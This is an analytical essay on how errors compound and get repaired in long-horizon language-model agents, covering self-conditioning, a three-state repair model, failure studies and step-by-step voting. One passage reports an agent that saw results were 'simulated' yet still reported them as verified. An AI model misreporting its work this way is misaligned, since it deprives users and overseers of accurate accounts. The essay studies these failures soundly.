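We can't tell from the theory what a language model does after a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names one or more words, and the model has to look up their values and add them to a running total that starts at zero. The list of words serves as the plan, so any failure must be in execution.

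The researchers first gave the models one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, on 100 word lists each. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right every time, yet larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate, that would mean getting at least 4.5% of the steps wrong.

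The first turn is a little easier than the rest, since adding to zero requires no arithmetic, but arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failures. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When the user supplied the numbers and the model kept the total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when the model had to look up the numbers and keep the total. Formatting mistakes account for some of the errors. About one in ten samples had a badly formatted answer, which the researchers counted as wrong.

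Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which measures only whether the model updated its previous total correctly. If a model wrongly reports 50 and then adds 7 to get 57, the second turn counts as correct. Turn accuracy therefore excludes errors carried forward from earlier turns, but it still fell as the runs got longer. This could be because models do worse with any long context, or because the context contained their own mistakes.

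To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models still did worse than at the first turn, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because they chose the errors themselves, the result can't be explained by some runs being harder than others.

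Larger models could handle longer tasks, but they were still prone to self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but all three got worse as the proportion of errors in it rose. According to one of the paper's captions, self-conditioning affects larger models more than smaller ones.

But self-conditioning can't explain why most runs failed within 15 turns. The researchers counted a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contained no errors to condition on. Those early failures come from the chance of a mistake at each turn with an error-free history. Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first mistake. Ross and Bagnell had to assume the worst case there, that every later step would be wrong, but in the experiment accuracy declined gradually, depending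 on how many errors the history contained.

The suggested cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A model that reads 99 answers, many of which don't fit the instructions, might also infer that the user wants something other than the plain sum.

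### What thinking changed

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, however, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In this mode, the models write a chain of thought before each answer. Developers train this behavior with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones.

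The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the cause may be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Some evidence favors the second explanation: Gemma3-12B, with thinking turned off, stayed accurate for much longer when it could see only its most recent turns. Hiding earlier turns works for a running total, where the model needs only the last answer, but would fail on a task that depends on details from much earlier.

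Asking a model to reason step by step was not enough to stop errors from compounding. Gemma3 models stopped reasoning once the history showed only answers, even though the instructions still asked for it. Later accuracy still fell when the history also included artificial reasoning with errors. Telling the models to recheck their total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first but used up its context window sooner, and Qwen3 in thinking mode sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

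Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. The team searched for the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't add up even two. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking counterpart of V3, reached about 200, and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. The first version of the paper gives over 1,000 for GPT-5, and the latest gives 2,176. At a constant error rate with no repairs, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would require no more than about one mistake in 9,750 steps. A model that reasons in writing could make mistakes more often than that, because it can correct some before it answers.

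All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task repeats one simple operation. Sinha and colleagues note that fine-tuning might change the results, and that they did not study self-conditioning on tasks with varied actions. Their experiments show that a model's own errors can raise its error rate and that this isn't inevitable for next-token models, but they don't measure how large the effect is when an agent edits code or searches the web.

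### Training on the model's own output

The general remedy is on-policy training, or training a model on states it produces itself, mistakes included, instead of only on other people's correct examples. DAgger does this with an expert who supplies the right action for each of these states. That would take a lot of work for language models, since somebody would have to write a good continuation for each of the many ways a text can go wrong.

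Reinforcement learning needs only a score. If the model makes an error halfway through a proof, withdraws it and reaches a correct result, the reward makes everything in that attempt more likely next time, including the withdrawal. But if the model never recovers from a certain kind of error, there is no successful recovery to reward, whereas an expert in DAgger could still show it what to do. Developers can also train a model specifically to correct its own answers, which gives it more practice at recovery than it would get by chance.

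Sinha's thinking models fit this principle but are weak evidence for it, because they differ from the other models in both their training and how the software treats their history. A better test would be to switch off thinking in a model trained with reinforcement learning, insert errors into its history, and compare it with the same model before that training.

On-policy training may also become harder as models improve. At one error per thousand steps, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no mistakes, so they provide no practice at recovery. If the rare mistakes are the ones that ruin long runs, developers may have to plant errors in the training runs. When a wrong action is irreversible, the model can learn to limit the damage, but only a lower error rate will prevent that damage.

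## What changes when errors can be repaired

LeCun's formula has room for only two conditions: correct so far, and wrong for good. Real runs spend much of their time between the two. An agent may have written a faulty function but not yet submitted it, and a failing test could still lead it to the fault. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a model with three states that allows for this. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed, and at each step it moves between these states with fixed probabilities:

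| Current state | Clean at the next step | Contaminated at the next step | Failed at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At each step, q is the chance that a clean run picks up an error, r is the chance that a contaminated run gets rid of it, and b is the chance that the error becomes fatal, for instance because the agent makes a payment based on it. If r is zero, the chance that a run is still clean after n steps is (1 − q)^n, which is LeCun's formula again.

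### A worked case

Wang and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 and follow the run for 100 steps. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real agents. With no repair, about one run in ten avoids irreversible failure through step 100, compared with about six in ten when r = 0.25. The table also gives results from the same model for two more repair rates and a longer run.

| Repair rate r | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps | Not failed after 1,000 steps |
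|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% | about 1 in 7 trillion |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% | 3 in a million |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 73% | 7.5% |

If the agent has to hand in its work at step 100, only the clean runs count, because any error still present then becomes part of the answer. The values in the two columns are close when repair is fast, because few runs are contaminated at any given moment.

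### The long-run hazard

A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. Once a run is contaminated, it stays that way until either a repair or a fatal step ends the episode. The chance that the episode ends badly is

b + (1 − r − b)b + (1 − r − b)²b + … = b/(r + b)

A clean run picks up an error with probability q per step, and a fraction b/(r + b) of those errors turn out to be fatal. The hazard of irreversible failure in a long run is therefore approximately

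h ≈ qb/(r + b)

In the worked case, the rate of fatal errors is 0.03 × 0.05/0.30 = 0.005 per step, or one in 200 steps. With r = 0, the rate is q, or 0.03.

The exact value is slightly different. After enough steps, the clean group C and the contaminated group X shrink by the same factor, 1 − h, at every step:

(1 − h)C = (1 − q)C + rX

(1 − h)X = qC + (1 − r − b)X

Eliminating C and X gives h² − (q + r + b)h + qb = 0. The hazard is the smaller solution, which is 0.0046 for r = 0.25. The approximation is a little too high because it ignores the time a run spends contaminated, when it can't pick up a new first error. It works well when the error rate is low compared with the rate at which contaminated episodes end.

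Since h doesn't change with the length of the run, survival still declines exponentially. With r = 0.25, half of the surviving runs fail every 150 steps, compared with every 23 steps without repair. That is a large improvement, but 99% of runs still fail within 1,000 steps.

The exception is b = 0, where no error is fatal. The share of clean runs then settles at r/(q + r), which is 89% in this example, and stays there however long the task is. This process is stable in the sense used earlier, because deviations keep occurring but don't build up. A Tower of Hanoi solver with unlimited moves is an example.

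A very small b may be good enough in practice. A solver that makes an error on 3% of its clean steps and repairs errors at r = 0.25 has at least a 50% chance of surviving a million steps if no more than about one in 43,000 errors is fatal. Under LeCun's formula, the same odds would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 million steps. Keeping actions reversible can therefore improve the odds of success as much as a huge increase in accuracy would.

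How much repair helps depends on how r compares with b. If errors usually become fatal before anyone can fix them, h is close to q, and a slightly higher r changes little. When r is much larger than b, h is close to qb/r, so doubling r, halving q or halving b would each roughly double the length of a run.

The model leaves out two effects that probably matter. It assumes that a run with twenty errors is as easy to repair as a run with one, although the self-conditioning experiments suggest that each additional error in the history makes the next step less reliable. It also assumes that an old error is as likely to be repaired as a new one, but in the Hanoi example, undoing the wrong subgoal took one move at the start and seven at the end. If r falls as an error ages, the constant-rate model overestimates the chance of repairing errors that survive their first few steps.

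### Wrong steps come in clusters

The largest set of measurements comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, which examines 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 repairs to software projects and 102 analyses of biological data. The researchers released part of the collection as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They count a step as wrong if it is a decision that changes the state of the task, is mistaken given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first such step in each run. Their agreement on its location was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

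| Chance that the next step is wrong | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the two columns would be the same. Reading the software row as q = 0.03 and r = 0.6 would badly overestimate repair, because a correct step after a wrong one may leave the error in place, like the legal moves that followed the wrong subgoal in Hanoi. Annotators labeled the last step correct in about 84% of the failed runs in these two domains.

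The large ratio between the columns also doesn't prove that errors cause more errors, because the figures pool easy and hard tasks. Suppose that agents get half of their steps wrong in 8% of runs and only 1% of their steps wrong in the rest, and that errors within each run are independent. If all the runs are equally long, the chance of a wrong step is 3.1% after a correct step and 40.8% after a wrong one, which is almost exactly the pattern for software engineering. The chance is higher after a wrong step only because the run is then probably one of the hard ones.

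Other evidence suggests that part of the effect is causal. Wang and colleagues identify two study designs that support causal claims. In the first, Sinha and colleagues inserted the errors themselves. The second compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task. In those runs, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the standard path if the previous call had done so. This comparison removes differences between tasks, but a departure isn't always a mistake, and an agent that has chosen a different route will naturally stay on it for a while.

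Most other findings of this kind are observational. For example, GPT-4 in a coding harness called SWE-agent eventually got 90.5% of its edits accepted, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some files are harder to edit than others, so the failed edit may not have caused the drop.

The TRAVERSE researchers also had language models sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. We would expect this decline if contamination builds up, but the percentages depend on a model's judgment about causes, and two such judges agreed only moderately on this question (kappa 0.64).

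### How often agents recover and how often they notice

The TRAVERSE study counts a run as recovered if the agent makes an identifiable first mistake but still solves the task. This happened in 343 runs, or 30.5% of those with such a mistake. Agents solved about 58% of the runs in which annotators found no single first mistake, as calculated from the study's counts. Recovery rates varied widely between domains, and the differences seem to depend on how much feedback the environment gives.

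If 30.5% is roughly the chance that an error ends in repair, r/(r + b), then the hazard is about 0.7q and runs last only about 1.4 times as long as they would with no repair, whereas agents in the worked case with r = 0.25 repair 83% of their errors. The 30.5% figure could be too low or too high as an estimate of repair, because runs that repair their first mistake and then fail because of another count as unrecovered, while runs that succeed because the mistake didn't matter count as recovered.

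In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged in its later reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When agents did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. Without a visible sign of failure, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. If the detection and recovery figures cover about the same runs, agents noticed their mistake but failed to recover in at least 31% of the runs with a first mistake, since they noticed in 61.5% and recovered in only 30.5%.

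These figures are less certain than they might seem from the number of runs. Language models judged whether an agent had noticed its mistake, and the researchers call the findings on recovery and detection "directional". Most of the runs come from models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and newer models may well recover more often.

The assumption that each failure begins with a single mistake is a simplification. In 588 runs, 43% of all failures, the annotators couldn't find one decisive error, and the runs seem to have gone wrong through several weak decisions. These runs have no clear counterpart to the three-state model's step from clean to contaminated.

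The researchers conclude that catching the first error matters more for reliability on long tasks than making fewer errors, and they trained a small verifier called Scout to find that first error. The hazard formula doesn't support that ranking. The hazard is the error rate q multiplied by the fraction of errors that prove fatal, so halving either has the same effect. With a repair rate of about 30%, halving the fatal fraction means repairing 65% of errors. The recovery figures don't show whether this is easier in practice than halving the error rate.

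### Evidence that agents leave unused

To recover from an error, an agent must notice it, locate it and repair it, so r can be small even when the agent is fairly good at each of these. An agent that notices 60% of its errors, locates half of those and repairs half of the ones it locates recovers from only 15% of its errors.

The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied show where this sequence breaks down. In 68 of them, signs of the mistake appeared before the failure, but agents acted on those signs in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to a list of gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs the contrary evidence was already available when the agent made the error, so the agent could have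 avoided the error as well as repaired it.

Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the whole error, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop came back in a different form. In the model's terms, the run was still contaminated. The annotator estimated that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs.

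We can't work out r from this sample because it contains only failed runs, but some of those runs include successful repairs. In 11 of the 88 runs where people had already marked a decisive error, the new annotation placed the origin of the failure later than the marked error. In most of these 11, the agents had repaired the marked error and then failed because of a different one.

The study reports no human check of its AI annotations. The annotator, Claude, placed the origin of the failure within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible. Some agents also never had the chance to recover. In 55% of the annotated runs from one system, Magentic-One, a content filter blocked a call by the coordinating agent, and the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The finding that agents overlook evidence seems worth taking seriously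 because each record points to a specific place in the run, but the exact percentages could change when people check the annotations.

### Sudden collapse

Chen and colleagues argue that the outcomes of long runs are bimodal, meaning that a run either goes fine or derails catastrophically rather than declining gradually. They call the assumption that errors compound independently a useful null model. They rely mainly on Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

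Constant rates can still produce bimodal outcomes, however. In the worked case with r = 0.25, 58% of runs are clean after 100 steps, 36% have failed and only 6% are in between. The share of surviving runs declines exponentially, but any one run can still break down abruptly. If the rates are constant, a run that is clean at step 1,000 is as likely to break down in the next 100 steps as it was at the start. We could test this by looking at when runs break down, but not by counting the good and bad runs at the end.

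Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, compare the collapse of agents to water reaching its boiling point. They gave agents simulated puzzles and varied how many items the agent had to track (the state size) and how many conditions linked its actions. In the main puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and failed every time at 20 or above. They argue that gradually accumulating errors would produce a smoother decline.

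But the success rate can drop sharply without a threshold in the agent. Suppose a task has 40 steps and a larger state raises the error rate per step from 1% to 8%. With no repair, the success rate falls from 67% to under 4%. The researchers also chose this puzzle for their main tests partly because it had shown a large drop in a pilot study. They mainly varied the difficulty of each step, so the result is better evidence of how q depends on the amount an agent has to track than of how errors accumulate over time.

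Their comparison of what fails first is more useful here. The agents kept a written record of the puzzle's state, which the researchers could compare with the real state at every step. Among runs that collapsed near the boundary, the record stopped matching the real state before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, depending on the puzzle and model, typically two steps earlier. An invalid action came first in at most 3%. The three-state model assumes this order, with contamination before visible failure. The warning period may be longer than two steps, because the researchers counted the record as failed only when its average agreement with the real state dropped below one half.

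### Error cascades

An error cascade is an unbroken stretch of steps during which the agent's picture of the task is wrong. In the three-state model, the chance that a cascade lasts more than k steps is (1 − r − b)^k. With r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the average cascade lasts 3.3 steps, and fewer than one in 1,000 lasts longer than 20. Very long cascades would be much more common if their lengths followed a power law. For example, if the chance of lasting more than k steps were 1/k, 5% of cascades would exceed 20 steps. Waiting for agents to correct themselves would then be much riskier, since a few long cascades would account for much of the damage.

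Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, report that the sizes of error cascades follow a power law, and relate this to self-organized criticality, a theory of how sandpiles and similar systems produce avalanches of every size. The paper's appendix weakens this claim by showing that, on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff both fitted the cascade sizes better than a pure power law did. Independent errors produced too little clustering and too few large bursts. A simple model that switches between a correct and an incorrect state, which is the three-state model without its fatal state, captured more of the pattern. A mixture of tasks with different repair rates would also produce more long cascades than any single rate does.

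According to the paper's conclusion, the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime. In the customer-service runs, early signs of trouble predicted later failure only modestly. They ranked a run that would fail above one that would succeed in 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well. Larger cascades appeared in longer runs, but longer runs have more room for them whatever the mechanism.

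In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, agents abandoned wrong beliefs quickly but also frequently abandoned correct ones, so both r and q are high in the three-state model. Such an agent would often be wrong but seldom for long, and the main danger would be that it took an irreversible action while it was wrong.

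## Splitting a plan into small steps and voting on each

In the three-state model, halving the error rate q roughly doubles the length of a run. Splitting the task into steps so small that the language model usually gets each one right, then asking for each step several times and taking a vote, can lower q without a better language model. This can make the steps extremely reliable, but it does much less to make the plan they come from reliable.

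### How errors travel down a hierarchy

Suppose a planner splits a goal into two subgoals, splits each of those in two, and continues for ten levels, making 1,023 planning decisions to produce 1,024 steps. Also suppose that each decision and each step has an independent 0.001 probability of being wrong, and that a wrong decision spoils every step beneath it. A step then succeeds only if it and all ten decisions above it are right. About 1.1% of steps fail, so an average run has about 11 failed steps, compared with about one if the plan were always correct.

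Every level contributes about equally to the expected damage. The top decision is wrong in only one run in 1,000 but spoils all 1,024 steps when it is, whereas errors in the steps themselves are about a thousand times as common and spoil one step each. Checking is therefore most efficient at the upper levels, because the 31 decisions in the top five levels are only 1.5% of the tree but account for almost half of the expected damage.

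The calculation assumes that an error in one step does not make errors in later steps more likely. This is doubtful when the steps share one long context, because Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history make later errors more likely. Running each subtask in a fresh context removes that history, but an error can still spread if a subtask passes on a wrong result, such as an incorrect board position.

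*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents fail as tasks get longer. It analyzes 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, which were lengthened by inserting steps or joining several tasks. The paper distinguishes sub-plan errors, such as missing or misordered steps, from action errors, where the plan is right but the command is wrong. In one robot run, the plan called for an arm to pick up a second cube while it was still holding the first, though either grasp would have been fine on its own.

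A language model sorted the 1,995 failures by cause. Planning errors made up 95% of failures on the robot tasks, 79% on the database tasks, 75% on the web tasks and 37% on the operating-system tasks. The paper concludes that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. But it breaks the failures down by domain and model, not by task length, and it puts sub-plan and action errors in the same category, so we can't tell from these figures whether bad plans or bad steps increase faster as tasks get longer.

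On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. If each level had only added another subtask with a 93% chance of success, the later rates would have been 86%, 79% and 74%. The combined tasks were evidently harder than the success rate on the shortest tasks would suggest, and the robot ran in an open loop, so the model could not notice a dropped cube. On the web and operating-system tasks, Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably luck, which would exaggerate the later decline.

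### Subtasks in fresh contexts

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model split up its own input. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the context window. The model writes code that inspects parts of the prompt and calls a language model on them, and only a short extract of the printed output enters the main context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes recursive models in general as using a stack of frames. Each call opens a new frame, and the model reads only the top one. When the call ends, its frame is discarded and only the answer returns to the caller, so a wrong line in a subtask reaches the caller only if it affected the answer.

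The gains can be large. One test required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58 with one level of sub-calls, and 76 with three. But with a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, deeper recursion often lowered its scores. On a related test, its score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which recurred in the sub-calls.

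They also measured how much the choice of subtasks matters. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems made of interdependent subproblems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself and 50.6% as a recursive model. When the prompt included hints on how to decompose the problems, it solved 65.6%. In mathematics, recursion without hints reduced the score from 26% to 5.6%, and the hints raised it to 32%. The model and the tools were the same with and without hints, so a good decomposition was worth a great deal. (Some of the gain over GPT-5.2 alone probably comes from being able to run code, especially in chess, where the score rose from 37% to 93% without any hints.)

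### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Voting on each step applies an idea from early computing. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably when any of its parts might fail at any moment. His basic device was the majority gate, which takes three copies of a signal and outputs the value that at least two share.

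Suppose each copy is wrong independently with probability η, and the gate itself malfunctions with probability ε. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the gate works and the majority is wrong, or if the gate malfunctions and the majority is right, so the new error rate is

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε = 0.01, the error rate settles at about 1.03% no matter how many rounds of voting there are. In a plain chain of gates with the same ε, the signal would be wrong 43% of the time after 100 gates. Voting keeps the process stable if ε is below 1/6, but the error rate can't fall below ε because the last gate can always fail. Fully independent copies also triple the hardware at every stage, so von Neumann went on to a design that carries each signal on a bundle of many wires.

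Language-model systems have an advantage here, since an ordinary program can count the votes almost without error.

### How MAKER works

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a voting system called MAKER and used it to solve the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi. It has three components:

- **One call per move.** Each call to the model receives the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the position that results, and the software passes that position to the next call. No call sees the earlier transcript.
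- **A vote on every move.** The software repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.
- **Discarding suspect answers.** The software throws away any answer that is badly formatted or exceeds 750 tokens, and asks again.

To see how reliable the vote is, let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are identical. Consider any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. It contains j wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. All winning and losing sequences pair up in this way, so the same ratio holds for the whole vote, and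 the chance of choosing the wrong answer is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

At p = 0.99, a single answer is wrong once in 100 times. A vote with k = 3 is wrong about once in 970,000 times, and with k = 4 about once in 96 million. Raising the chance of a correct vote to the power of 1,048,575 gives the odds for the whole puzzle:

| Chance that one answer is right | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
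| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 99% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), or 4.1 for p = 0.99 and k = 4. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success at p = 0.99, a million steps need k = 4 and a billion need k = 6.

Voting depends on small steps. If each call had to produce a block of m moves, two answers would agree only if all m moves matched, and the chance that the whole block was correct would be p^m. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with p = 0.99 and the same 95% target, blocks of 100 moves would double the total cost, and blocks of 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

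For the full run, the team chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because they estimated that it would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models. They set k = 3, which gives at least a 95% chance of success if the error rate is below about 0.36%. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One run can't establish a success rate, but the number of undecided moves also fell exponentially after the third vote, as the theory predicts. In earlier tests on sampled moves, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, as we would expect if fresh contexts prevent the decline that Sinha and colleagues observed.

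MAKER lowers q but leaves r at zero. If a vote goes wrong, the next call receives the wrong position as though it were correct, and nothing in the system checks for the mistake.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Tower of Hanoi had become a test case a few months earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models to write out complete solutions. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, according to Meyerson and colleagues' summary, but their success rate then fell to zero. Giving them the algorithm barely helped. The Apple team took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

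*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen with the model Claude Opus as co-author, replied that a full list of moves can exceed the models' output limit, and that the models could write a short program to generate the solution. Khan and colleagues (2025) similarly attributed the failures to the lack of tools in the test. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) had models work through the puzzle in stages and still saw failures at around eight disks, so output limits don't seem to be the whole explanation.

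The sharp collapse is only weak evidence of a limit on reasoning, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant error rate per move that solves five disks 90% of the time would solve eight disks 42% of the time and ten disks 3%.

In MAKER, a small model solved the puzzle with twenty disks when each move had its own context and was chosen by a vote. The failures with eight or ten disks therefore don't show that any individual move is too hard for a language model. But MAKER's success doesn't show that the model can plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code could solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a system can execute instructions reliably over a very long run.

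### Where voting fails

The supplied strategy works for an even number of disks. The usual strategy of this kind moves the smallest disk to the next peg on every other move, always in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With an odd number of disks, a solver that started in the same direction would build the tower on the wrong peg. Every vote could be unanimous, because each call would have followed its instructions. This is the wrong-subgoal error from the three-disk example, and voting on moves can't catch it.

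A model can also vote on the plan itself. Meyerson and colleagues describe a preliminary version in which the model proposes ways to split a task in two, then votes on the proposals in separate calls. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a problem with a well-known way to split it. On a software project, the model might not be able to reliably recognize a good split.

Voting also requires answers that can be compared. A Hanoi move is right or wrong and has one standard notation, but a paragraph or a function can be right in many forms. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, with its correct answers spread evenly over 20 wordings, and makes the same mistake the other 10% of the time. Each correct wording gets 4.5% of the votes, so the mistake is the most likely to win if only identical answers are counted together. A program or another model could group equivalent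 answers before the count, but its errors would affect the result.

The most serious problem is that the votes can share the same error. The formula holds only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, which a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee. Suppose that on one move in the million, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The average error rate hardly changes, but with k = 3 the vote on that move picks the wrong answer 77% of the time, and a larger k makes it worse.

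MAKER's data contain signs that different votes can share the same errors. In a test on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs had no errors in common. But in the full puzzle, when the researchers included long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected from independent errors. Discarding those answers reduced the number, which the researchers consider the main benefit of discarding them. One move still took 18 rounds to decide, for no apparent reason. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky phrasing can't cause errors in all of them.

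Another possible remedy is to take the votes from different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how different those models really are. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
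|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones that remain.

These figures don't directly give a failure rate for voting. MAKER's formula already assumes that all wrong votes go to the same answer. It would fail if models tended to err on the same steps, and agreement among wrong answers doesn't measure how often that happens. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors. Still, the results suggest that it isn't safe to assume wrong votes will be scattered, and that models from different companies are less independent than the number of companies would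 suggest.

### Dividing work among agents

Many multi-agent systems give each agent a different part of the task instead of asking several agents the same question, which adds points of failure. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents with separate subtasks, each of which goes wrong independently with probability p. If a single error spoils the result, LeCun's formula applies with agents in place of steps, and the failure rate is at most n times that of a single agent. If a coordinator removes a fraction d of the errors, p becomes p(1 − d) and the upper bound falls from n times to n(1 − d) times.

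*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that systems whose agents coordinated reduced errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on financial tasks, where structured numerical answers were easier to verify. Agents working independently increased errors by 4.6%.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* gives much larger figures, apparently from the same study: errors grew by a factor of 17.2 with independent agents and 4.4 with a central coordinator. An increase of 4.6% and a factor of 17.2 can't describe the same quantity. Under the formula above, a factor of 17.2 would also require at least 18 agents, but the study's tests of team size used no more than nine. Both sets of figures suggest that coordination helps, but none of them should be used as a general multiplier for errors in multi-agent systems.

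Adding agents didn't always help either. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did best with seven members and got worse with nine. In MAKER, extra votes keep helping as long as the right answer is the most likely one at each step, because each extra call repeats the same small question without including messages from other calls.

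## Checking steps with an outside verifier

Voting fails when the model makes the same mistake each time it answers. A verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a step or a plan, can reject an answer on which every sample agrees, provided it has some other way to tell right from wrong. (A model judging its own work may not have one.)

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong step and *complete* if it never rejects a right one. Few real verifiers are both, so *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) describes them with two probabilities: β, the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and α, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sound verifier has α = 0 and a complete one has β = 1.

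Both numbers depend on what counts as a correct step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a program that accepts all legal moves and only legal moves is a sound and complete check of the rules. But it is useless for checking whether the solver is heading for the goal, because it would accept every legal move that followed from the wrong subgoal.

| Verifier | What it checks | Wrong work it accepts | Right work it rejects |
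|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes the stated theorem | None, unless the checker has a bug | Correct proofs in ordinary language |
| Plan validator | Whether a plan works in a formal model of the task | Plans that fail only because the model is wrong | Plans that work only in reality, not in the model |
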